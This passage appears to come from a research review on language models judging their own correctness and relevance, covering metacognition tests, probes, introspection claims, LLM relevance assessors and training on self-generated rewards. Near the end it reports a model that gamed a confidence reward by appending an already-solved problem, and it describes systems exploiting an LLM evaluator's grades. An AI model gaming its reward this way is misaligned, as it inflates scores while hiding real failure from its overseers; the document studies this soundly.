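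| Questions and model | Its own judgement | Average of all models | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Academic subjects, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
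| Scientific programming, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The average of all the models predicted a model's success better than the model itself did in six of the seven cases, and nearly tied with it in the seventh. Although the classifier had the advantage of learning from marked answers, its results on law and academic subjects suggest that a model's reasoning can contain signs of doubt that its final yes or no leaves out.

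These results fit Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models have little special knowledge of their own habits. The main weakness is that most of the analysis uses a single yes or no per question, a crude measure of confidence. The researchers also removed background passages from some questions, which may have left those questions ambiguous.

### Before and after the answer

Gemma's ability to reject some of its own wrong answers is compatible with this, because the two studies tested different judgements. Moran and Whiting's models had to predict whether they would succeed, whereas Gemma judged an answer it had already given. Seeing an answer provides new information: someone who can't say in advance whether they know the capital of Australia may write "Sydney" and then see that it is wrong. Moran and Whiting did ask some questions afterwards, but only of models that had answered correctly,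 and only about whether they could have done so without the extra context.

Moran and Whiting also used a stricter test, looking for knowledge that a model has about itself and other models lack. The Gemma experiments compared Gemma's verdicts with its own token probabilities, not another model's verdicts, so Gemma's signal might not pass that test. It would still catch mistakes, and an evaluative mechanism doesn't need private information. The station software, for example, can reject a false departure time using a timetable that anyone can read. Similarly, a reasoning model that tries a problem before saying whether it can solve it may not be showing self-knowledge, but trying the problem is a sensible way to find out.

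Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, measured judgements of both kinds in 20 models. After each of 452 questions, a model could keep its answer or withdraw it. The measure was

withdrawal gap = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn.

On 72 other questions, the model had to choose in advance whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit.

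| Model | Withdrawal gap, in percentage points | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 | 98.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.9 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | at least 97% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at withdrawing its mistakes but hardly ever asked for a hint. Cacioli concludes that judging an answer afterwards and regulating the approach beforehand seem to be separate abilities. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.17, but with 20 models the true value could plausibly be between −0.29 and 0.57.

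The scoring is another possible explanation. A model could earn at most half a point after taking a hint, so answering directly was the better choice whenever it had more than a 50% chance of being right. Sonnet's average credit on these questions was 0.91, so it rarely had a reason to ask for help, and its confidence beforehand may have been reasonable.

The decision to withdraw an answer is also an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers on the main questions, although nearly all of those Cacioli scored were right. Five other models kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. Such uniform behaviour could come from a fixed degree of caution, and a model might have useful information about its mistakes without acting on it. Cacioli worked alone and ran each test once, so the figures for individual models are uncertain.

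Other evidence suggests that models do act on some information about their mistakes. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), reasoning models answered questions and later had the option to abstain. In all 16 model-dataset combinations, the model abstained more often on questions it had got wrong. However, the models' reported confidence was more closely related to whether they would commit to an answer than to whether the answer was correct.

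### What correctness probes detect

The difference between committing to an answer and being right also matters for probes. Models endorse most of their right answers, so a probe trained to find right answers may have learned to find endorsed ones instead. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers:

| | Model endorses | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 5 |
| Wrong | 15 | 10 |

A probe that detected only endorsement would have an AUROC of 0.67 for correctness on these answers, which is modestly better than chance, even though it would give a high score to all 15 of the wrong answers the model endorses.

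Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where models misjudge whether an answer is correct. Four models with up to 14 billion weights answered each of a set of mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether each was correct. The main comparison was between right answers the model confidently rejected and wrong answers it confidently endorsed.

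Lu trained simple probes on one subject, using only the answer key, and tested them on the other. A probe for correctness should have scored right answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for that order. Lu also separated the activation pattern associated with correctness from the one associated with the model's own judgement, and only the second carried over reliably to the other subject.

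The conflict cases came from questions that the models answered inconsistently, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur in normal use. A more elaborate probe might also do better. But a probe that works on a new subject may be detecting what the model believes about that subject, which would match Yax and colleagues' finding that consistency is the signal that generalises.

A probe can also succeed because different models find the same questions hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from before it answered. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used those of a different model that had read the same question. If a model's activations contain private information about whether it will answer correctly, probes that use them should predict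 better than probes that use another model's.

On the full test sets, probes using a model's own activations mostly predicted its correctness no better than probes using another model's. The three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, were compared in pairs, and both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that predicted one model's success therefore largely predicted the other's too. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant for all three models, but they had no advantage in mathematics.

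The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers, which is consistent with the model retrieving stored information about the topic. This doesn't contradict Moran and Whiting's result, because they measured models' stated confidence. A model's activations could contain a little information about its own memory that doesn't affect the confidence it states.

### Do models have access to their own states?

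Some researchers claim that models have privileged access to their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with human hunger, which you can feel but other people have to infer from your behaviour.

A model's correct report about itself doesn't prove that it has direct access to what it reports. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) found that a language model could infer its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is, from a sentence it had just written. But another model that read the same sentence did just as well, so the first model could have relied on the text alone.

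*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies this objection to two well-known kinds of experiment. In the first, models predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the input predicted the labels equally well. In the second, models try to detect tampering with their activations. The models could not reliably tell this tampering from changes to the input, so they may have noticed only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet establish metacognitive monitoring in language models.

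Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) are among the best evidence on the other side. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a researcher adds an activation pattern for some concept, such as writing in capitals, while the model handles an unrelated request, then asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. In at least some trials the model named the concept, which is harder to explain as a general sense that something is wrong.

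*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes the stronger claim that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways. It introduces a set of tests called Introspect-Bench and reports that the ability arose without training aimed at it, but that performance did not carry over easily between models or tasks. This claim is hard to reconcile with the results of Moran and Whiting, or of Blandfort and Pawar, though the tests may be measuring different things.

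*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. It cites a study by Song and colleagues (2025) in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own token probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

This dispute matters less for judging correctness than it may seem. Noticing a concept that someone has inserted is an impressive ability, but it doesn't give the model facts about the world, such as a train's departure time. Privileged access would help most where a model's memory has gaps that other models don't share, and Ashuach and colleagues found their small advantage in such cases.

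### When guessing pays

A model can have useful information about its own uncertainty without expressing it in its answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces language models' confident falsehoods to two stages of their development.

During pre-training, a model learns some facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues relate the errors it generates to how well its probabilities would sort true statements from false ones. Take an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then, roughly,

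share of generated errors ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

If a model would wrongly judge whether a statement is true or false 10% of the time, at least about 20% of what it generates will be false. This bound assumes that possible errors far outnumber valid statements and that the model is well calibrated. It follows that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

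The argument also suggests how a model could correct an answer it had just got wrong, which puzzled Huang and colleagues. Judging one existing answer is easier than generating a valid one, because to generate a valid answer a model must in effect judge every candidate it might have produced.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Suppose two models face 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60 and have a 30% chance on each of the others, but only one of them admits its doubts:

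| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score if each wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | 44 |
| Admits doubt | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose two models have the same information about their own knowledge, but one guesses when unsure and the other abstains. The usual scoring ranks the guesser higher, and a large enough penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues expect developers to keep optimising for scores on the most influential benchmarks, so they want the designers of those benchmarks to stop penalising abstention.

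The scoring rule used in training can change how often a model admits uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The model, which had rarely abstained before, then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 18 correctly and 27 incorrectly. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

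Under this reward, a model could get the maximum score by never answering. Qwen3-8B still answered some questions, and those it declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward for abstaining and found that this controlled the trade-off between answering more questions correctly and giving fewer wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

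In both studies, people set the reward for answering "I don't know", and it was the same for every question. To choose which new questions to decline, a model therefore also needed some information about where it was likely to be wrong.

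## How well do models judge whether their answers are relevant?

Suppose a researcher is marking a model's answer to "When does the last train leave?" She can mark it for correctness if she knows the departure time, but to mark it for relevance she needs to know what the person asking wants, which they may not have said. The question usually means the last train from this station tonight. But a track worker might ask it to find out when the line will be empty, and would also need to hear about the goods train at 02:00.

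### Three definitions of relevance

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, define relevance by the searcher's information need, meaning what they want to find out rather than the words they type. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which has run shared tests of search systems since 1992, traditionally has people write this need down as a "topic". A topic has a title that goes to the search system, a description of what the searcher has in mind, and a narrative that often specifies which documents count as relevant (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*). For the passenger, the title might be "last train", the description "when tonight's last train leaves this station", and the narrative "timetables count, histories of the line do not".

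Assessors then grade documents against the need. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 3. A text gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer it, 2 if it contains an answer that is unclear or buried, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and gives the exact answer. The history of the railway gets 1. It would get 2 if it mentioned the 23:10 departure in its last paragraph.

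The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with rules. One of these, the maxim of relation, is to be relevant, which means saying what suits the purpose of the conversation at that point. Listeners assume that speakers follow this rule, so they can work out what a reply implies. If a passenger asks about the last train and a member of staff answers "There's a night bus from the stop outside", the passenger can conclude that the last train has gone, although the reply doesn't mention trains. A reply about the history of the line breaks the maxim unless the passenger can find a similar implication in it.

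Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed Grice's idea into a theory in which relevance is a matter of degree. A remark is more relevant to a person the more it usefully changes their beliefs (its cognitive effect) and the less effort it takes to process. "Forty minutes after 22:30" has the same effect as "23:10" but takes more effort, so it is less relevant. The theory has no units for effect or effort, so we can use it to rank some replies but not to score them.

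The three definitions can disagree about the same reply:

| Reply | Grade for the information need | Maxim of relation | Effect and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| "23:10" | 3 | follows it | large effect, little effort |
| "23:10", when the passenger already knows | 3 | follows it, since she asked | almost no effect |
| "There's a night bus outside" | 1 | follows it by implication | large effect, some effort |
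| History of the line | 1 | breaks it | little useful effect, much effort |

In all three, the standard comes from the person asking or from the purpose of the conversation. None mentions a goal of the judge's own, but all require the judge to know or guess a good deal about someone else.

### A model that grades its own replies

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to grade its work as it writes. They added new tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2, a model from Meta, and each new token stands for a verdict. The model generates these verdicts in the same way as it generates words. When a question comes in, the system works as follows:

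1. The model emits a token for whether looking something up would help.
2. If it would, a search program fetches several passages, and the model labels each one relevant or irrelevant.
3. The model writes a candidate sentence from each passage and grades how far the passage supports it: fully, partly or not at all.
4. It grades the usefulness of the reply from 1 to 5.
5. The software combines the grades and keeps the best candidates.

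The usefulness grade comes closest to a judgement of the reply's relevance, because it concerns whether the reply is helpful and informative, regardless of whether it is true. With the default weights, a candidate's score is

score = probability of the text + passage relevance + support + 0.5 × usefulness.

Passage relevance is the probability the model gives to the label "relevant". Support counts full support as 1 and partial support as 0.5, and usefulness runs from −1, if all the probability is on grade 1, to 1, if it is all on grade 5. Two candidates for the passenger might get these grades:

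| Candidate | Passage relevance | Support | Usefulness | Weighted sum of grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "23:10", from a timetable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| History of the line, from an encyclopedia | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The probability of the text can add at most 1 to the score, so the history would score lower even if the model had been certain of every word in it. The grades can therefore override the process that generated the text, as an evaluative mechanism must be able to do.

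Asai and colleagues got their training labels by giving GPT-4 written instructions and a few examples for each kind of label. They collected between about 4,000 and 20,000 labels of each kind and trained a smaller model, the critic, to imitate them. The critic then inserted labels into about 146,000 training examples, from which the final model learned to produce the labels by ordinary next-token prediction. The final model's standard for a useful reply therefore came from the researchers' instructions, by way of GPT-4 and the critic.

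Some agreement was lost on the way. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's verdicts of each kind themselves, and measured how often the critic matched GPT-4:

| Verdict | GPT-4 matches the researchers | Critic matches GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to look something up | 95% | 93.8% |
| Relevance of a passage | 95% | 80.2% |
| Support for a claim | 90% | 93.5% |
| Usefulness of the reply | 80% | 73.5% |

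Usefulness ranked last at both steps, partly because neighbouring grades such as 4 and 5 are hard to tell apart. Annotators later examined 50 samples of the final model's output. They mostly agreed with the model's judgements about passages and support, but Asai and colleagues did not ask them about its usefulness grades.

The whole system worked well for its time. The smaller version correctly answered 54.9% of a set of questions about obscure subjects. A Llama 2 model trained on the same questions and answers, but without passages or grades, got 48.7% when it was given passages in the test. The two models differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the usefulness grade.

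### Guessing the question from the answer

*Ragas* measures the relevance of an answer by working backwards. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. A second model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The software compares each generated question with the user's question by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and takes the average:

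answer relevance = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ),

where q is the user's question and qᵢ is one of the n generated questions. Suppose the reply is "The last train leaves at 23:10" and the model generates three questions:

| Generated question | Similarity to the user's question |
|---|---|
| "What time is the last train?" | 0.9 |
| "When does the final service depart?" | 0.8 |
| "What happens at 23:10?" | 0.4 |

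The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.7. The reply is as relevant as it could be, but one odd guess lowered the average from 0.85. Even a direct answer to a simple question rarely reaches 1. In the example on Ragas' documentation page *Response Relevancy*, a reply that correctly gives the requested date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.92.

The method would give the reply about the night bus a low score because the generated questions would all be about buses, even though the reply contains what the passenger needs to know. It can also give a high score to a useless reply such as "The last train leaves at its scheduled time", which would lead to exactly the right generated question but gives her no useful information.

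AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, a reimplementation of the method, partly guards against empty answers by setting the score to zero if the model flags the answer as noncommittal. But it would presumably also give zero to "I don't know, ask at the ticket office", which would help a passenger more than the history of the line.

*Ragas* tested the method by having ChatGPT answer 50 questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to be incomplete. Human annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair, and the score matched their choice 78% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other in about 90% of cases. *ARES* (2023) trained a separate judge model for answer relevance, which was on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate than *Ragas*.

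### How far models agree with people

Two assessors can agree by luck, especially if both of them call nearly everything relevant. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two assessors agree on 80% of documents. If each calls half of the documents relevant, they would agree on 50% by chance, and κ is 0.6. If each calls 80% of them relevant, they would agree on 68% by chance, and κ is 0.38.

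On some tasks, models agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 judged whether images and captions matched. Its κ with each of three annotators was between 0.57 and 0.61, while the annotators' κ with one another was between 0.64 and 0.68. On other tasks, models and people hardly agree. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people and two models rated 280 papers for their relevance to a review. The κ was 0.31 between the two people, −0.01 between one of them and ChatGPT, and 0.17 between the other and Claude.

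These tasks differ in how much of the standard for judging answers the model could read. A caption describes what the picture should show, whereas a paper's relevance depends on what the reviewers mean to write. The tasks and models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Keller and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the description of the information need. On a TREC collection with topics written by people, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached a κ of 0.56 with the human assessors when it was given the full topic. κ fell to 0.31 when it was given only a topic that a language model had written from the query, and rose to 0.44 when the model writing the topic was also given a few documents that people had marked relevant or irrelevant. The judge was the same model throughout, with the same goals or lack of them, but it agreed more closely with the assessors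 when it had better information about what the searcher wanted.

But a missing description doesn't explain everything. Keller and colleagues also used two collections of real web queries with no written topics. The table shows the share of documents that assessors judged relevant.

| Assessors | 2019 queries | 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Models with only the query | 71% | 63% |
| Models with the query and a description and narrative written by a model | 60% | 51% |
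| People | 44% | 32% |

Spelling out a possible need made the models stricter and increased agreement among four models. But the models still judged relevance much more generously than people did.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured this score inflation in four small models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 3, the models graded passages higher than people did in 45% to 67% of cases and lower in 5% to 12%. Their agreement with people, measured by κ, was between 0.09 and 0.24. *TRUE* (2025) reports somewhat better agreement for its own method, with κ of about 0.20 to 0.45.

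The small models' confidence did not help identify these mistakes. On the 2019 queries, Gemma's confidence averaged 98.7% for passages it rightly accepted and 98.9% for those it wrongly accepted. The models did better at comparisons. When Yu and colleagues asked which of two passages was more relevant, then asked again with the order reversed, the models gave inconsistent answers on 24% to 45% of pairs. On the other pairs, they chose the better passage 85% to 93% of the time. So the models had some information about relevance that their grades and confidence largely did not reflect.

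Wording could also mislead the models. Yu and colleagues put the query at the start of irrelevant passages. Gemma then gave most of these passages the top grade, though Qwen and Mistral were less affected. A judge like Gemma might well accept a history of the railway as relevant to "When does the last train leave?" if the passage began with that question. Adding a sentence that answered the query in different words usually raised the grade only to 1 or 2.

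### Replacing human assessors

Human assessors are slow and expensive, so search researchers would like to use models instead. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared model and human assessments of 77 entries from 19 teams at TREC. Both ranked the entries in much the same order. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that a model's judgements can replace manual ones for measuring a search system's overall performance.

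Two judges can rank systems the same way even when their individual grades differ. A judge that overrates every system equally raises all the scores without changing their order, and random errors tend to cancel out over many documents. However, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work in which model judgements reproduced the ranking of systems on some measures but not on others. And when a chatbot checks a single reply to a passenger, there are no other errors to cancel out its own.

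In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) used the same TREC results to dispute the conclusion. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.89 over all the systems, but only 0.51 among the best 20, which means the rankings disagreed about which system was better in about a quarter of the pairs in that group. The overall figure was high partly because it included weak systems that any judge could have put at the bottom. Clarke and Dietz concede that noise may explain part of the disagreement, since people had assessed only 27 queries.

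Their other objection is that the evaluation can be circular, because a search system can sort its results with the same language model that an evaluator uses to grade them. To exploit this, Clarke's team had entered a system that sorted its results by a language model's judgements. It came fifth in the automatic assessment and 28th in the human one.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everybody did something similar, by re-sorting every system's results using the evaluator's own grades. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by those grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human grades. Among the top five systems, τ was −0.40, which means the two sets of grades tended to rank them in opposite orders.

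The re-sorting did improve the results according to the human grades, so the model's judgements contained real information about relevance. But once the systems had used those judgements to choose their results, the same judgements could no longer measure how good the results were. Likewise, a chatbot that picks the reply it grades as most relevant may pick better replies, but its high grade for the chosen reply is not independent evidence that the reply is relevant.

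*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a compromise in which models decide the cases they are confident about and people decide the rest. Yu and colleagues' results are evidence against using this approach with small models, because the ones they tested were just as confident when they were wrong.

Clarke and Dietz also argue on principle that only people can set the standard, because search systems exist to serve people. That may be right about whose needs count, but it doesn't show that only people can judge those needs. The assessors in the web-query tests graded results for strangers who had searched on Bing, so they had to work out someone else's need, just as a model does. Having needs of their own may have helped them, as the stake claim would predict.

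### Do models favour their own text?

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as the tendency of a model acting as judge to favour its own outputs over those of other models. The concern dates back to at least *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024).

A model's bias towards its own text is hard to measure because that text may actually be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this problem for tests that only ask a model whether its own text is better than another model's. If a model prefers its own answer in 70% of pairs and impartial readers prefer that answer in 65%, bias explains at most a small part of the model's preference. If the readers prefer it in only 40%, the model is clearly biased, though perhaps only towards a style that it also writes in.

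Clarke and Dietz cite Balog and colleagues (2025) as finding that model judges are substantially biased towards search systems that use language models to rank results. Yu and colleagues cite the same work as finding that model judges have no general bias towards text written by models, even models of the same family. The two findings are compatible, because a judge and a ranking model can rate the same documents as relevant without the judge favouring documents that a model wrote.

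Keller and colleagues likewise found no sign that models agreed more with people when they judged from topics (descriptions of what a searcher wants) that they had written themselves. The effect was not statistically significant on two collections and was very slightly negative on the third. But the documents being judged came from elsewhere, so a model might still be too lenient when judging its own replies.

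### Judging one's own reply

Most of these results come from models judging documents or other systems' answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model judges the relevance of its own. Self-RAG grades its own replies, but no person checked its usefulness grades. The *Ragas* experiment is a small direct test, because ChatGPT both wrote the answers and judged them. It agreed with the annotators 40% of the time when it chose the more relevant answer in each pair, and 52% of the time when it scored each answer out of ten. With 50 pairs, neither figure is clearly different from guessing. The model dates from 2023 and one answer in each pair was deliberately incomplete, so the result is weak evidence of how current models judge their own attempts at a helpful reply. Researchers have more evidence on how well models judge whether their answers are correct.

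Results on documents should carry over to some extent to a model's own answers, because comparing a text with a question is much the same task whoever wrote the text. A model that can give the railway history a 1 when it comes from an encyclopedia can presumably do the same when the model wrote the history itself.

The judge's independence may not carry over when a model grades its own replies. Suppose the model assumes that the passenger is at the central station and replies "23:10", which is the right time for that station. If it makes the same assumption when it grades the reply, it will approve the reply. The passenger, who is at a suburban station, would see the problem at once. The model that had learned an old timetable had a similar problem, but its mistake was about the trains rather than the person asking. Having the goal of being relevant wouldn't be enough for the model to know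 where the passenger is, though it might lead the model to ask.

In a better test, people would write down what they want before asking a model a short question. The model would see only the question, answer it and grade its own answer, and each person would then grade the same answer against what they had written. Having the model grade its answer again after seeing what the person wrote would show how many of its misjudgements came from not knowing what the person wanted.

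## What happens when a model is rewarded by its own judgement?

A model that grades its own answers can also learn from the grades. Reinforcement learning usually rewards answers that match an answer key or please a rater, but the training software can instead use the model's own judgements or confidence as the reward. If self-evaluation is enough, the model should improve without any outside standard. Researchers can test this by checking its answers against a key that was not used in training.

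Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because training tests a model's judgement more severely than asking it for a verdict does. A model might tell good from bad quite well among its current answers and still give high grades to the odd new ones it learns to produce in training. Clarke and Dietz found something similar in search systems, where a model's relevance grades stopped being a good measure once the systems had used them to choose their results.

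Researchers often call this kind of reward intrinsic, meaning only that the software computes it from the model's own probabilities or answers. People still choose the formula, the practice questions and when to stop, so the objective comes from outside the model. This reward is also nearly the opposite of a curiosity reward, because it favours certainty over surprise.

### The gap between generating and verifying

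Some answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is right. Self-training depends on a similar gap between finding and checking. If a model recognises good answers no better than it produces them, its judgements provide no useful signal for training.

One way to measure the gap is to ask how much more accurate a model's answers are if it keeps only those it approves. Suppose a share a of its answers are right, and it approves a share t of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones. Then

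gap = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × w) − a.

The gap is positive only if t is larger than w. In the trivia experiment described earlier, Gemma got 75.5% of its answers right and approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. So about 81.6% of the approved answers were right, a gap of about 6 percentage points.

In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two abilities more simply. They gave three FLAN-T5 models sets of words, such as "dog, frisbee, catch, throw", and asked for a sentence using all of them. People judged the sentences, and each model then judged its own. The last column below shows how many verdicts would have been right if the model had always given whichever verdict was right more often.

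| Size of model | Good sentences | Right verdicts | Right verdicts if always the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million weights | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3 billion weights | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| 11 billion weights | 60% | 66% | 60% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that evaluating is simpler than generating, though they call this experiment preliminary. But a yes-or-no verdict is easier to get right by luck than a good sentence is. The two smaller models would have judged better by rejecting everything. They may still have approved good sentences more often than bad ones, but these percentages don't show it.

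In a second, more informative experiment, a model answered reasoning questions, judged its answers and tried again whenever it rejected one. Accuracy rose on eight of the twelve tasks in the main results, fell on three and stayed the same on one. The largest rise was from 50.7% to 57.2%, on a logic task. Pang and colleagues then used the self-evaluations as a reward in training, and report that accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%.

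### Rewarding certainty

A model doesn't have to give a verdict to supply a reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for how concentrated its token probabilities are while it writes. They call this quantity self-certainty:

self-certainty = −(1 / (n × V)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(V × pᵢⱼ),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gave to token j at position i.

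Take a vocabulary of four tokens and an answer of two. At the first position the model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives

−¼ × (ln 2.8 + 3 × ln 0.4) = 0.43.

At the second position the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives 2.08. The self-certainty of the answer is the average over the two positions, 1.25. It would be 0 if the model had spread its probability evenly at both positions.

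Self-certainty is a first-order signal, like the consistency that Yax and colleagues measured. Its formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so it can be just as high for a wrong departure time as for the right one.

Intuitor has the model attempt each problem seven times, then adjusts the weights to make attempts with above-average self-certainty more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained one copy on the true answers and another with a reward for giving the most common answer among its attempts.

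| Accuracy in % | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Writing code | Predicting what code outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Reward for the true answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Reward for the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Reward for self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, the model got most of the benefit of the true answers without seeing them. It also did better than the other copies on code, which none of them had trained on, but this advantage depended on the strength of the penalty for drifting. With no penalty, its code score was 8.1%, lower than before training.

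Some of the improvement in experiments like this has little to do with mathematical knowledge. An even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.2% on school mathematics before training and 71.1% after. Before training, it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of what it learned must have been how to give an orderly answer, and it presumably knew a good deal of the mathematics already.

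The same study shows how a model can exploit a confidence reward. In one run, a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. The frozen copy gave the solved problem a high confidence score, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation when the model in training scored its own answers, with the scorer changing as the model did. Self-certainty still separated that model's right answers from its wrong ones, and did so better than for the copy trained on true answers.

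### Ranking reasoning by the final answer

Confidence in the whole text can be high just because most of the text is routine. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, therefore look only at the final answer. A model writes ten solutions to a problem, each beginning with a different token. The software finds the final answer in each and computes

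confidence = average over the answer's tokens of (highest probability − second-highest probability).

If an answer has two tokens, and the top two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 for one and 0.9 and 0.05 for the other, its confidence is the average gap, (0.30 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.575. The method then ranks the ten solutions by confidence. A reward model learns to predict the ranking, and reinforcement learning trains the original model to produce solutions that would rank highly.

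The table compares the trained models with the originals. It also shows how the originals performed when they wrote ten solutions and the software picked the most confident one.

| Accuracy in % | Original model | Most confident of ten | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school mathematics | 53.7 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic word problems | 79.4 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, school mathematics | 85.6 | 89.2 | 88.1 |
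| Phi-2, common-sense questions | 54.5 | 58.9 | 61.1 |

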